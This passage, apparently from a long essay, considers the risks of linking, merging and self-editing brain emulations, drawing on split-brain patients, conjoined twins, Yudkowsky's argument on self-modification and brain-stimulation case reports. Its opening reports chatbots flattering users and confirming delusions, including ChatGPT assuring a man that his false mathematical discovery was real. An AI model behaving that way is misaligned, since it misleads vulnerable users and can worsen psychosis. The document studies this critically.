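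Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the idea and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Her delusions went away after she was treated in hospital with antipsychotic drugs. Three months later she became ill again, having stopped the antipsychotics, restarted her prescribed stimulants and continued her long chatbot sessions. She had also been short of sleep before the first episode, and both stimulants and lost sleep can contribute to psychosis, so nobody can say how much the chatbot contributed.

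Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman (2025) reported in The New York Times that Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked whether this was real, and the chatbot assured him that it was. His belief collapsed after he described the discovery to a different chatbot, which rated it extremely unlikely to be true.

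The leading explanation is that the user and the chatbot reinforce each other. Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues (2025) compare this to folie à deux, in which two people who live closely together come to share a delusion. Chatbots tend to agree with users and to adapt to what those users have already said. A user who states a strange idea gets a more elaborate version back, becomes more confident and states it more strongly in the next message. Isolated people, and those who already have trouble testing their beliefs against reality, would be most at risk.

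Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) modelled a chatbot that tends to tell users what they want to hear, and found that even a perfectly rational simulated user could grow confident of something false. This happened even when the chatbot said only true things, since it could choose which ones to mention, and even when the user knew that it might be flattering them. The model shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens to real people.

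Population data don't settle that either. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time. But Berta Moreno-Küstner and colleagues (2018) pooled surveys from many countries and found that about 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder in any year. At that rate, about three million of ChatGPT's users would have one in any year even if the service had never harmed anyone.

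Østergaard and colleagues also searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use may have had harmful consequences, including 11 with delusions. Staff had no routine reason to ask about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher. The search had no comparison group, however, and some of these patients might have developed a different delusion without a chatbot. The case reports give good reason to think that chatbots can strengthen a delusion, but it is much less clear how often they cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

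Brooks got out of the loop by asking a source outside it. An emulation that used a program through a screen could check the program's claims in the same way. If the program wrote directly into its memory, however, the emulation might never suspect that it needed a second opinion.

### Extra limbs, and implants that people lose

Adding a limb seems much less dangerous. The Third Thumb is a robotic finger that people strap to the hand and control with their big toes, according to Scientific American. Inverse reports that Paulina Kieliba and colleagues at University College London fitted it to 36 people. After five days of use, the brain's activity patterns for the different natural fingers had become more alike. Kieliba found this striking because the brain's representation of a hand stays stable even after amputation. When the researchers scanned some participants again about a week later,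 the change had mostly faded.

Other changes happen faster. *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb* (2021) describes people who trained for a few minutes with a different robotic finger. When they imagined grasping objects while wearing it, the brain's signals to their forearm and hand muscles followed a new pattern. People can even feel that they own an extra limb that does nothing. In *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm*, Guterstam, Petkova and Ehrsson (2011) placed a rubber right hand beside each volunteer's real one and made both feel like the volunteer's own. The volunteers' skin reacted when the researchers threatened either hand.

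These results suggest that the brain changes how it represents the original body when it adapts to an addition, but none of them resembles a breakdown. An emulation that used a dozen extra limbs for years might become clumsy with its original hands, though there is no human evidence on additions of that size.

Brain implants show what can happen when people come to rely on a device connected to their brain. In a trial in Melbourne that began in 2010, 15 people with epilepsy received implants that warned them when a seizure was likely. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six of them. Some felt more confident and in control, while others described serious distress or a loss of control. One woman felt that she and the device had become one. When the company that made it ran out of money, she had to have it removed, and she grieved for it as a lost part of herself.

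Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, became the first person to receive an implant from the company Neuralink in 2024. Within weeks most of its fine electrode threads had slipped out of his brain, and he lost much of his control over a computer cursor. Engineers restored it by changing the software, but he has described the time in between as very hard. (Electrodes that alter mood raise a further problem, since they can affect whether the patient wants to keep them.)

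Grief of this sort is a sane reaction to a real loss. An emulation would be more exposed to it, because an expired licence could remove a sense or a skill overnight. Operators could reduce the shock by withdrawing the addition gradually, giving the emulation time to relearn how to manage without it.

### People whose brains surgeons have divided

The best evidence on direct coupling comes from people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half mainly handles touch from the opposite hand and sight from the opposite side of the visual field, and the left half usually controls speech.

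In *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis and colleagues describe a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but had no idea why. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) recounts another famous case, in which a boy asked about his future answered "racing driver" with his right hemisphere and "draftsman" with his left. Results like these persuaded many researchers that each half of a divided brain has its own mind.

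But the patients say they feel unchanged, and they behave normally in company. They can report, aloud or with either hand, where a light flashes anywhere in view. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on his left, even if he answered aloud or with his right hand. This shouldn't happen if the half of the brain that saw the pictures had a separate mind that controlled only one hand.

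This remaining unity has several possible causes. Signals may cross through deeper structures that surgeons leave intact, and each half of the brain has some control over the arm on its own side. The halves may also learn to cue each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. De Haan and colleagues, who include people from opposing sides of the dispute, conclude that the evidence can't yet show whether a divided brain has one conscious mind or two. They also consider the intermediate possibility that two minds share some experiences but not others.

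New patients have made the separation look more complete in some respects. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people after surgeons had completely cut their corpus callosum. One of them correctly showed where the researchers had touched her finger in all 26 trials when she answered with the same hand. When she had to show the matching place on the other hand, she was right in only 4 of 30 trials, no better than guessing. She also insisted she felt nothing when they put an object in her left hand.

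A fourth patient still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, at the back. The researchers expected him to combine what he saw on both sides but not what he touched, yet he passed every test, including 10 out of 10 when matching touches between hands. Most of these tests had few trials, and they measure whether information crosses between the hemispheres, not whether anyone is conscious of it. But brain scans support the results. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found widespread coordination between the hemispheres in patients with such remnants, and severe disruption only in those with none.

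The patient had had six years to adapt, and the researchers think his brain rerouted signals through the surviving fibres (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). Bekir and colleagues note that some earlier patients with similar remnants still had trouble with certain tasks when doctors tested them within months of surgery.

Engineers therefore shouldn't assume that a thin link would keep two emulations separate, because even a modest one might integrate them thoroughly over a few years. The comparison has limits, since the two halves of this man's brain had developed together for 22 years, while two strangers' brains would start with no common code. The patients offer some reassurance about disconnection. They lost the largest link in the brain and usually stayed sane, though some found at first that one hand moved against their will.

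### Twins with a bridge between their brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. Brain images show a band of tissue between them that their neurosurgeon calls a thalamic bridge, according to The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind*. It connects one twin's thalamus, the brain's sensory relay, to the other's. Grierson (2011) reports in *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?* that Krista flinched when Tatiana had an injection eight hours after their birth. Tests some months later found that images reaching Tatiana's eyes also produced activity in Krista's visual cortex.

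The philosopher Tom Cochrane has collected documentary and newspaper reports about them. In *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2020), he writes that Tatiana can describe what Krista sees when her own eyes are covered, and that each can move some of the other's limbs. Krista objects when Tatiana eats ketchup. The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self* describes Tatiana crying out "I hate it!" when Krista tasted spinach dip.

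People who know Krista and Tatiana still see them as plainly two people. The twins have different personalities, argue, and can sleep at different times. After Tatiana hurt herself sledging, Krista said she had felt it but it hadn't hurt. Cochrane thinks the twins most likely share some experiences while remaining separate subjects. He admits that their behaviour would also fit two entirely separate streams of experience, with information passing between them. No scientist had published a thorough first-hand study of them when he wrote, and film-makers tend to choose the most surprising moments.

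The twins' emotions matter most for stability. Their mother says that when one gets angry the other automatically does too, and that she has never seen one happy when the other wasn't. This kind of feedback could keep escalating between Ann and Ben. But the twins calm down again, so for ordinary upsets the feedback between them must stay below the critical level. They are developmentally delayed, for reasons that may have little to do with the bridge, and otherwise function fairly normally. They have also had the link since before birth, while an adult emulation would have to adjust to one after decades of having a private mind.

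### Merging two emulations

In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Sotala and Valpola argue that merging two minds would be like a split-brain operation in reverse. If Ann and Ben were both emulations on the same computer, connecting one of her neurons to one of his might be no different from connecting two of hers. Existing links between people are far cruder. Zohny and Savulescu describe a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, in which two people each sent a third person their decision on whether to rotate a block in a game like Tetris. The third person couldn't see the game and received the decisions as magnetic pulses to the visual cortex.

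Sotala and Valpola base their account of merging minds on how attention works. An area of the cortex can often represent any of several things, and the one with the most support from neighbouring areas tends to win. This is why much of the cortex usually represents the same object at the same time. With enough connections between two brains, each could influence which one wins in the other, until they shared a single focus of attention. The signals would be meaningless at first, and both brains would have to learn what they predict. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years.

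Slow learning would give operators time to watch for trouble, but it would also make early tests misleading. The fraction c that crosses between Ann and Ben would probably rise as they learned to respond to each other, so they could be stable in the first week but become unstable in the third month.

Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that nobody knows what sort of merging would leave a mind sane. They cite Carl Shulman's suggestion that willing emulations could try many versions of merging on copies of themselves and delete the failures. This might work technically, but each failure could be a person who had broken down, and the merged mind might not agree to be deleted even if the copy had consented before the merger.

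A merged mind could also be sane but want something that neither original wanted. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge to promote their cause, then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Preferences might also interact in ways no one could predict. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala lists distinct minds among the constraints that keep people recognisably human. He writes that the idea of personal identity might lose its meaning if large groups joined their brains and copied one another's memories.

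Keeping her own focus of attention could help Ann stay distinct while connected to Ben. Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's cortex, might allow separate streams of thought to draw on one store of memories. Controlling the link herself could also help. Zohny and Savulescu treat voluntary control and the ability to disconnect as signs of a shallower merger. They add that a gradual merger might preserve each person's psychological identity, whereas a sudden one could amount to the death of both and the creation of someone new. But even a gradual merger, like a long series of gentle edits, could leave little of Ann.

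A more cautious plan would be to copy knowledge but not values. Sotala and Valpola consider it an open question whether this is possible. It seems easier for some memories than others. Ben's knowledge of organic chemistry might transfer without changing what Ann cares about. But his memory of a teacher humiliating him includes a judgement of the teacher, so Ann might start to resent a man she had never met.

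They also ask whether merged minds could separate again without serious damage. If Ann and Ben cut the link after a year, each might regain a separate focus of attention but remember both childhoods. Restarting them from checkpoints would bring back the two people who had agreed to merge, but neither would remember that year.

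## Why a brain may tolerate editing badly

Self-modification would change model neurons directly, in ways that learning might never produce, whereas linking two emulations would change their brains gradually as each learned to respond to the other. The best-known warning about self-modification is *Growing Up is Hard*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky favours making people smarter, but he thinks many enthusiasts imagine that a brain has dials that only need turning up.

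### Yudkowsky's argument

Dourado worries that an emulation would be badly suited to its surroundings. Yudkowsky applies a similar idea inside the skull, where the surroundings of each part are all the other parts. The essay is informal, but its argument has five premises:

1. Every part of a brain is adapted to the other parts as they are now.
2. Evolution makes brains robust against conditions that earlier brains often met, and only sometimes against anything else.
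3. An edit that enlarges or strengthens one part usually creates conditions that no brain has met.
4. Each edit a brain absorbs leaves it less able to absorb the next.
5. Some kinds of madness take time to appear, and a mind may not notice its goals shifting a little at a time.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who upgrade themselves by trial and error must become wise enough to edit safely before their edits break their minds or change what they want. If the parts of a brain depend on each other this closely, even one well-meant edit is risky. If each edit also uses up some of the brain's tolerance for change, the tenth is more dangerous than the first. And if madness can appear late, testing each edit on a copy for a week won't make it safe.

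He thinks an intelligence that understood the whole brain could edit it safely, changing one part while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. He is warning people who would edit themselves without that understanding.

### Williams syndrome and psychosis

Yudkowsky takes his main example from *The Symbolic Species*, a book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. People with Williams syndrome are missing a short stretch of one copy of chromosome 7. They are extremely friendly, even to strangers, and talk fluently, but have great trouble with shapes and arithmetic. In Deacon's account, the back of the cortex is too small while the frontal lobes are spared, so frontal signals that direct attention to people and speech dominate the rest. Yudkowsky concludes that enlarging the frontal cortex might also go wrong, even though a larger frontal cortex is one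 of the differences between humans and chimpanzees.

*Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports some of the anatomy. It reports that the deletion covers 26 to 28 genes and that patients' brains are 10–15% smaller than usual. Areas towards the back that handle vision and space are small even for a brain of that size. The cerebellum is smaller than normal but large relative to the rest of the brain. Patients' average IQ is between 50 and 60, though some score as high as 100.

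Children with Williams syndrome start speaking late, according to Becerra and Mervis (2019) in *Age at Onset of Declarative Gestures and 24-Month Expressive Vocabulary*, so Yudkowsky was wrong to write that they often speak early. Becerra and Mervis cite a study of 49 toddlers with the syndrome, in which 37 had spoken vocabularies at or below the fifth percentile at 18 months. Language later becomes a strength only relative to the children's other abilities. Their frontal lobes don't seem to work normally either. *Williams syndrome*, a paper on anxiety in people with the condition, lists problems with inhibition, working memory and attention, which all rely heavily on those lobes.

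The cause of the friendliness also looks more complicated than Deacon's account suggests. Chen and colleagues link it to changes in the circuits that connect the prefrontal cortex with the amygdala, which is involved in fear. They also report that neurons grown from patients' cells took unusually long to reset after firing, so the deletion affects individual cells as well as the balance between regions. According to *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model*, one of the missing genes could restore some movement skills in affected mice but had no effect on their unusual social behaviour.

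Williams syndrome is still decent evidence that a brain's parts depend on each other. People with an extra copy of the stretch of chromosome deleted in the syndrome can also have anxiety, attention problems and intellectual disability, so both too few and too many copies of these genes can do harm. But the deletion acts in every cell from conception, whereas an edit to an adult emulation would alter a brain that had already developed. People with Williams syndrome also generally think coherently and stay in contact with reality. The syndrome therefore suggests that a single change can have many side effects, but not that those effects together cause madness.

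Yudkowsky's other example, psychosis, is closer to what he fears. He lists two hypotheses, too much dopamine in one place and too little glutamate in another, and infers that a gentle imbalance can drive a person mad. Both remain leading hypotheses, though neither explains every case. But the imbalance may not be gentle. A large fault might be hard to find if it differed from patient to patient, and the antibody illness described earlier causes psychosis by removing a large share of one type of receptor. Psychotic disorders are also uncommon, so most brains are robust enough for ordinary life.

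He also points out that drugs, tumours and lack of sleep can all cause psychosis. This matters more for editing than the size of any imbalance, because if many different faults lead to the same state, engineers could cause it without altering dopamine.

### Asking why evolution didn't do it first

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offer a way to sort risky edits from safer ones. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why humans haven't already evolved it. If the trait would have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, evolution could have produced it, and the relevant conditions haven't changed since, then its absence is a warning that it probably has a drawback nobody has noticed.

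The genetically engineered "Doogie" mice had better memories than ordinary mice because they made more of one component of the NMDA receptor. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, note that the mice were also more sensitive to pain, which would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild. They warn that such drawbacks can appear long after the enhancement or be too subtle to trace back to it.

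Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of exception. The first is a changed trade-off. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so a more active brain could have starved a forager in a bad season. People with plenty of food can easily get the extra calories, and an emulation needs only electricity.

A second exception arises because evolution favours whatever spreads genes, which may not be what people value. Anxiety, jealousy and quickly fading pleasure may have helped our ancestors have children. If that is why we aren't happier, someone who would rather be content can accept having fewer children in exchange.

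The third exception covers things that evolution couldn't do or hasn't had time for. No animal could grow a silicon chip. Evolution can also get stuck when every small step makes things worse. A smaller appendix gets infected more easily, which may be why the organ hasn't disappeared. Useful genes also spread slowly. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

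Bostrom and Sandberg add that evolution's lack of a particular tool doesn't explain why it never made an improvement if it might have reached the same result by another route. No gene can rewrite chosen synapses from outside, as an engineer could in an emulation, but the Doogie mice show that a small genetic change can improve memory. So an edit that strengthens memory still requires an explanation of why evolution didn't already make that improvement. The results of this test differ considerably between edits to an emulation.

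| Edit | Could evolution have done it? | Likely reason it didn't | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every neuron 1,000 times faster | no | cells can't work that fast | no special warning |
| Add a tenth more cortex | yes | food, and the size of the birth canal | old costs gone, but the new tissue must fit the old |
| Raise the usual mood | yes | content people may strive less | a known cost, perhaps worth paying |
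| Strengthen lasting memory | yes | unclear, perhaps pain or clutter | warning |
| Remove the need for sleep | unclear | sleep does more than save energy | warning |

A favourable result removes only one reason for suspicion. Bostrom and Sandberg stress that any particular intervention can still fail or have side effects.

Critics say the test is based on too much trust in evolution. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that iodine supplements and coffee both seem to work. A reader replied that iodine corrects a deficiency rather than enhancing a healthy brain. Coffee does enhance healthy people, but it can disrupt their sleep, and regular drinkers often get headaches when they stop. The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object that evolution is far from optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply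 that their test is meant to find the ways in which evolution isn't optimal, and that someone who overrates evolution will mostly get false alarms.

Evolution's standards differ from ours for many traits, and there we have less reason to respect its design. But both standards favor sanity, since a forager who lost contact with reality was in trouble by either one. The parts of a brain also depend on each other, whatever purpose they evolved to serve. Bostrom and Sandberg remark that a mediocre technician could turn a new BMW into a device for collecting rainwater. That car no longer has to be drivable, whereas an edited emulation still has to think with the brain it has altered.

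### Twenty edits

Small risks can add up even if every edit looks safe. Suppose an emulation makes 20 edits and each has a 98% chance of doing no harm by itself. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them does harm is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Edits can also interact. One might raise the emulation's mood and another reduce its need for sleep, and the two together might produce something like mania. Twenty edits form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If each pair has a 0.5% chance of a bad interaction, the chance of no harm at all is

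0.98²⁰ × 0.995¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.26

The pairs matter little at first but soon dominate.

| Edits | Pairs | No harm, ignoring pairs | No harm, counting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 90% | 86% |
| 10 | 45 | 82% | 65% |
| 20 | 190 | 67% | 26% |
| 40 | 780 | 45% | 1% |

The figures of 2% and 0.5% are invented, but the calculation clarifies Yudkowsky's claim that tolerance runs out. If edits never interact, the twentieth is as risky as the first, and only the total risk grows. If they do interact, the first edit still carries a 2% risk, but the twentieth can clash with 19 earlier ones and carries a risk of about 11%, even if nothing in the brain has worn out.

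The result could be worse, because three edits might cause harm together even if every pair among them is harmless, and 20 edits form 1,140 groups of three. It could also be better, because some changes help each other. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which two drugs together eased impairments in mice with the Williams deletion, though neither did anything alone. In the simulated fly described earlier, weakening one class of synapse removed a fault. An engineer who understood the interactions could choose edits that compensated for each other, as Yudkowsky's hypothetical intelligence would.

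If the risks of different edits are independent, harm from one edit is no evidence about the risk of another. Independence is unlikely when the same engineers design every edit using the same theory of the brain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their theory is badly wrong, in which case each edit has a 20% chance of doing harm, and that otherwise all their edits are safe. The average risk per edit is still 2%. But, leaving interactions aside, the chance that 20 edits all turn out harmless is about 90%, compared with 67% if the risks were independent. The first harmful edit would prove the theory wrong and raise the risk of the next edit to 20%, so the engineers should stop at once.

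The risk also depends on the brain's structure. If the 20 edits fell into four groups of five, and edits in different groups couldn't affect each other, only 40 pairs would remain and the chance of no harm would rise from 26% to 55%. In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Upgrading*, Yudkowsky compared reading the brain's low-level workings to understanding a painting pixel by pixel. He proposed working on the connections between the brain's modules instead, because they might use a simpler format, and then adding new modules or replacing old ones. This would limit bad interactions if the brain has separate modules. But Williams syndrome suggests that a single change can affect movement, hearing, fear and friendliness together, though the syndrome involves many genes, each active in many places.

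### Brains already absorb a lot of change

Yudkowsky's claim that a brain's parts are matched to each other seems too strong, because brains can differ and change a lot and still work. Healthy adults' brains vary in volume by hundreds of cubic centimetres, and in how many receptors they have for dopamine and other transmitters. Billions of people drink coffee or alcohol, which alter brain chemistry, and everyone's synapses change whenever they learn something.

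The best reply is that this kind of change has already been through natural selection. Brains evolved to learn. Natural differences arise mainly from genes that many earlier people have carried, and they develop while the brain is growing, when its parts can adjust to each other. In people born blind, for instance, areas that normally handle sight take on touch and hearing. An adult brain can adjust much less. Drugs are a better comparison with editing, since brains did not evolve with many of them, but their effects usually fade, and some cause psychosis.

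This reply supports only a weaker version of the claim. Brains tolerate a wide range of variation, including some kinds that are new to them, and nobody knows the limits of that range. An emulation with working plasticity could also adapt to an edit if its engineers introduced it slowly, perhaps over several subjective months. This is much less reassuring if the edit changes the plasticity itself.

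### Small edits that someone can undo

A cautious emulation could copy only settings that exist in healthy people. For example, if its memory were average, it could copy the relevant settings from someone with a very good memory. Each edit would then stay within the range found in human brains.

A combination of traits can be new even if the level of each trait is familiar. Suppose each edit moves one trait to a level found in only one person in 20, and that these traits vary independently. About one person in 3.2 million has any given set of five such traits, or roughly 2,500 people alive today. For eight traits the figure is one in 26 billion, so probably nobody alive has them all. For 20 it is one in 10²⁶, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Real traits are correlated, which makes some combinations much more common and others rarer. But a mind that keeps adding exceptional traits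 will, after fairly few edits, have a combination that no human has had.

Edits towards the average are much safer. Someone who has always been severely anxious could reduce their anxiety to a typical level, and they would probably then resemble many people who already exist. This is closer to treatment than enhancement, and Yudkowsky's argument is a weak objection to it.

Engineers can also undo an edit to an emulation, which is impossible for most changes to a living brain. In the 1999 message, Yudkowsky said he would make backups and operate on a duplicate of himself. By 2009 he was less confident, because a duplicate might seem fine throughout the test and go mad later. Suppose testing catches 90% of the harm from single edits and pairs in the earlier example, and the engineers reverse every edit that fails. The chance that 20 edits leave no harm rises from 26% to about 87%. If half of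 the harm appears only after testing ends, the chance is about 51%.

Running the duplicate at high speed could fit a test of several subjective years into a few days. But the duplicate must also have varied experiences, since some faults might appear only after a bereavement or a serious failure. An edit can also change whether the mind wants to undo it, so somebody else may have to decide whether to reverse the edit.

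### Goals that would have changed anyway

Yudkowsky worries that an edited mind's goals might shift unnoticed. One objection is that people's goals shift throughout their lives, and they seldom mind. A man of 50 may want almost nothing he wanted at 15, and he usually thinks his present goals are better. If he accepts this change, it seems odd to fear the same change from an edit.

His approval is weak evidence, however, because he is judging the change by his new goals. Someone who had removed his own compassion wouldn't miss it, just as someone who had destroyed his own intelligence might be unable to regret the loss. Ordinary life also rarely changes people that much. Few kind adults become cruel in middle age, but an edit to the circuits behind compassion could make one cruel in an afternoon.

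The earlier distinction between changes that come from experience and argument and changes that come from a shifted parameter is not so clear. Puberty changes what people want largely through hormones, without giving them reasons, and hardly anyone regards the adult as a corrupted version of the child. A better distinction is whether people know how a change tends to turn out. Billions of people have been through puberty, so parents know roughly what sort of person to expect, but nobody would know this about a new edit until some minds had lived with it for years.

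## Changes that make further changes more attractive

Those minds would also decide what to edit next. If each edit made the emulated proofreader keener to strengthen his response to dopamine again, he could end up in a state he would never have agreed to at the start. This can happen even if no edit damages the brain and his reasoning stays sound.

### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in his LessWrong essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But suppose he is offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

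Alexander supposes that each version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing up to five more percentage points of pacifism. The original Gandhi would stop at 95%. But the Gandhi who decides whether to take the sixth pill is already at 95%, and he is comfortable with falling to 90%. After twenty rounds of five pills, he has $100 million and no reluctance to murder.

We can put rough numbers on what this costs him. Suppose a Gandhi values taking n more pills, in millions of dollars, at

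n − n²/10

The first term is the money, and the second, which grows faster, is his horror at what he would become. The total is highest at five pills, which matches Alexander's assumption. Once Gandhi has taken them, he starts counting from zero again and wants five more. The original Gandhi would value the possible outcomes as follows.

| Pills taken | Pacifism left | Value to the original Gandhi |
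|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 95% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 0 |
| 20 | 80% | −20 |
| 100 | none | −900 |

A second round of pills wipes out everything Gandhi gained from the first. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to set a fixed limit before he starts. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on one conspicuous option among many.

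Gandhi has to set the limit early because each pill raises the limit he would choose. If he waits until he has taken three, he will choose a limit of eight, which is worth only 1.6 to the original Gandhi. After six, he will choose eleven, which the original Gandhi would consider worse than taking none.

The limit also has to be very reliable. He gains 2.5 if it holds but loses 900 if it fails and he slides all the way down. If the chance of failure is more than about 1 in 360, he should refuse the first pill. An emulation that can edit its own willpower could hardly guarantee that its limit would be that reliable.

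A series of edits can level off. If each Gandhi were willing to go only half as far as the one before, he would lose five points, then two and a half, and so on, but never more than ten in total. The arithmetic is the same as for the feedback loop between an emulation and a program. If each step is 0.9 times as large as the last, his total loss approaches 50 points, and if the steps don't shrink, he eventually loses all his points. Whether real edits level off therefore depends on how much further editing each one prompts.

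### Whether contentment shows that a change was good

Asking an edited person whether they are glad they made an edit might not be a useful check, because the edit can change what they value. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), an uploaded man named Peer lets a program replace his ruling passion from time to time. He spends years turning table legs on a virtual lathe, makes well over 100,000 of them and finds the work completely absorbing. Then the program gives him another passion, and the table legs no longer matter to him.

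Peer's contentment is weak evidence that any particular passion is good for him, because he would be content with any passion the program chose. Suppose that half of all career changes are good, and that 80% of people who make a good change are content afterwards, compared with 30% of those who make a bad one. Learning that someone is content then raises the chance that the change was good from 50% to 73%. But if half of edits are good and an edit makes 99% of people content whether or not it was good for them, their contentment leaves the chance that the edit was good at 50%.

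Someone might reply that being content is what makes a life go well, so there is nothing further to find out. This is fairly persuasive for Peer, who chose the arrangement with his original mind and hardly neglects anyone when he carves table legs. It is much less persuasive for a father who edits away his interest in his children, because they would have good reason to complain even if he were as content as Peer.

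John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. An emulation might approximate this test by undoing an edit, keeping its memories of the edited life, and comparing the two lives. If it prefers the edited life both before and after the reversal, that is decent evidence in the edit's favour. If each version prefers its own life, their contentment doesn't show which life is better.

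### Rats and patients with a button

No real person can replace their interests as Peer does, but some have controlled an electrode in their own brain. The research began with rats in the 1950s. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a 2022 review, describes how James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where its brain had been stimulated. He and Peter Milner then let the rat trigger the current itself, and it worked hard and persistently to do so. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague gave hungry rats an hour a day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some chose stimulation so consistently that they starved.

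Each burst of current also made the next more attractive. Charles Gallistel found that rats ran faster towards the lever if he had given them a few free pulses just beforehand. This effect faded within minutes if the rat stayed away from the lever. An edit to an emulation wouldn't fade unless somebody had designed it to.

The best-known human case, and one of the least trustworthy, is that of a 24-year-old man known as patient B-19. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* describes how the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes into his brain in an attempt to make him heterosexual. The man agreed to this while in police custody for possessing marijuana. Heath sometimes gave him a button that stimulated the septal region, an area deep in the front of the brain that researchers had linked to pleasure. The man once pressed it 1,200 times in three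 hours, about once every nine seconds, and he protested whenever Heath took it away.

B-19 had epilepsy, and *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that he had also been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. Such a man would probably not have given up a source of pleasure willingly. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and seeing what he wanted to see in his data.

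Frequent pressing doesn't prove that someone is enjoying it either. In *Electrical self-stimulation of the brain in man* (1963), Heath reported on two earlier patients and concluded that people will stimulate some regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. One kept pressing because the current made him feel he was about to recover a memory, but he never did. Researchers still disagree about whether stimulating the septal region produced pleasure or only a craving for more stimulation, according to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*.

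*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a woman who is a closer match for the proofreader, because she could change the strength of the current as well as switch it on. She was 48 and had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found that the stimulation was also erotic, and at the worst stage she used it all day. She neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a chronic sore on the fingertip that turned the dial, according to the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She often tampered with the device to make it stronger. Over the last two years of this, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and of feeling unreal.

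She knew something was wrong. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. She had tried to set a limit, like Gandhi with his friend, but the other person gave in. She also set it after the compulsion had developed, when it was much harder to keep.

### A little happier

Other patients have wanted more stimulation without losing control of their lives. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When his stimulator needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten.

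At one volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At four volts his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At five volts he found the feeling fantastic but too much, and his anxiety jumped to 7. He and Synofzik agreed on three volts, which gave him roughly normal levels of both. The next day he asked to be "a little happier" for the next few weeks. Synofzik refused. The patient accepted this but later stopped coming to his check-ups.

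This may not be the start of Gandhi's slope, because the patient was at an ordinary level of happiness when he asked. He may have remembered the day before and sensibly judged that four volts was better. He also disliked five volts, so there was a limit to how much he wanted. Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins argued in 2012 that raising someone's happiness this way is not necessarily wrong, but that nobody had shown it would benefit them.

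Specialists disagree about how dangerous it would be to stimulate the brain's reward system. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that people who receive it will end up demanding more and more current. Schlaepfer replied that he had never seen even mild mania in patients when he stimulated another part of the reward system, and that the worst reaction to too much current was a tingling like that from too much coffee. They may disagree partly because Schlaepfer is describing patients whose settings a doctor chose, whereas Mayberg's warning best fits people who can get more current whenever they ask.

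### Choosing to be manic

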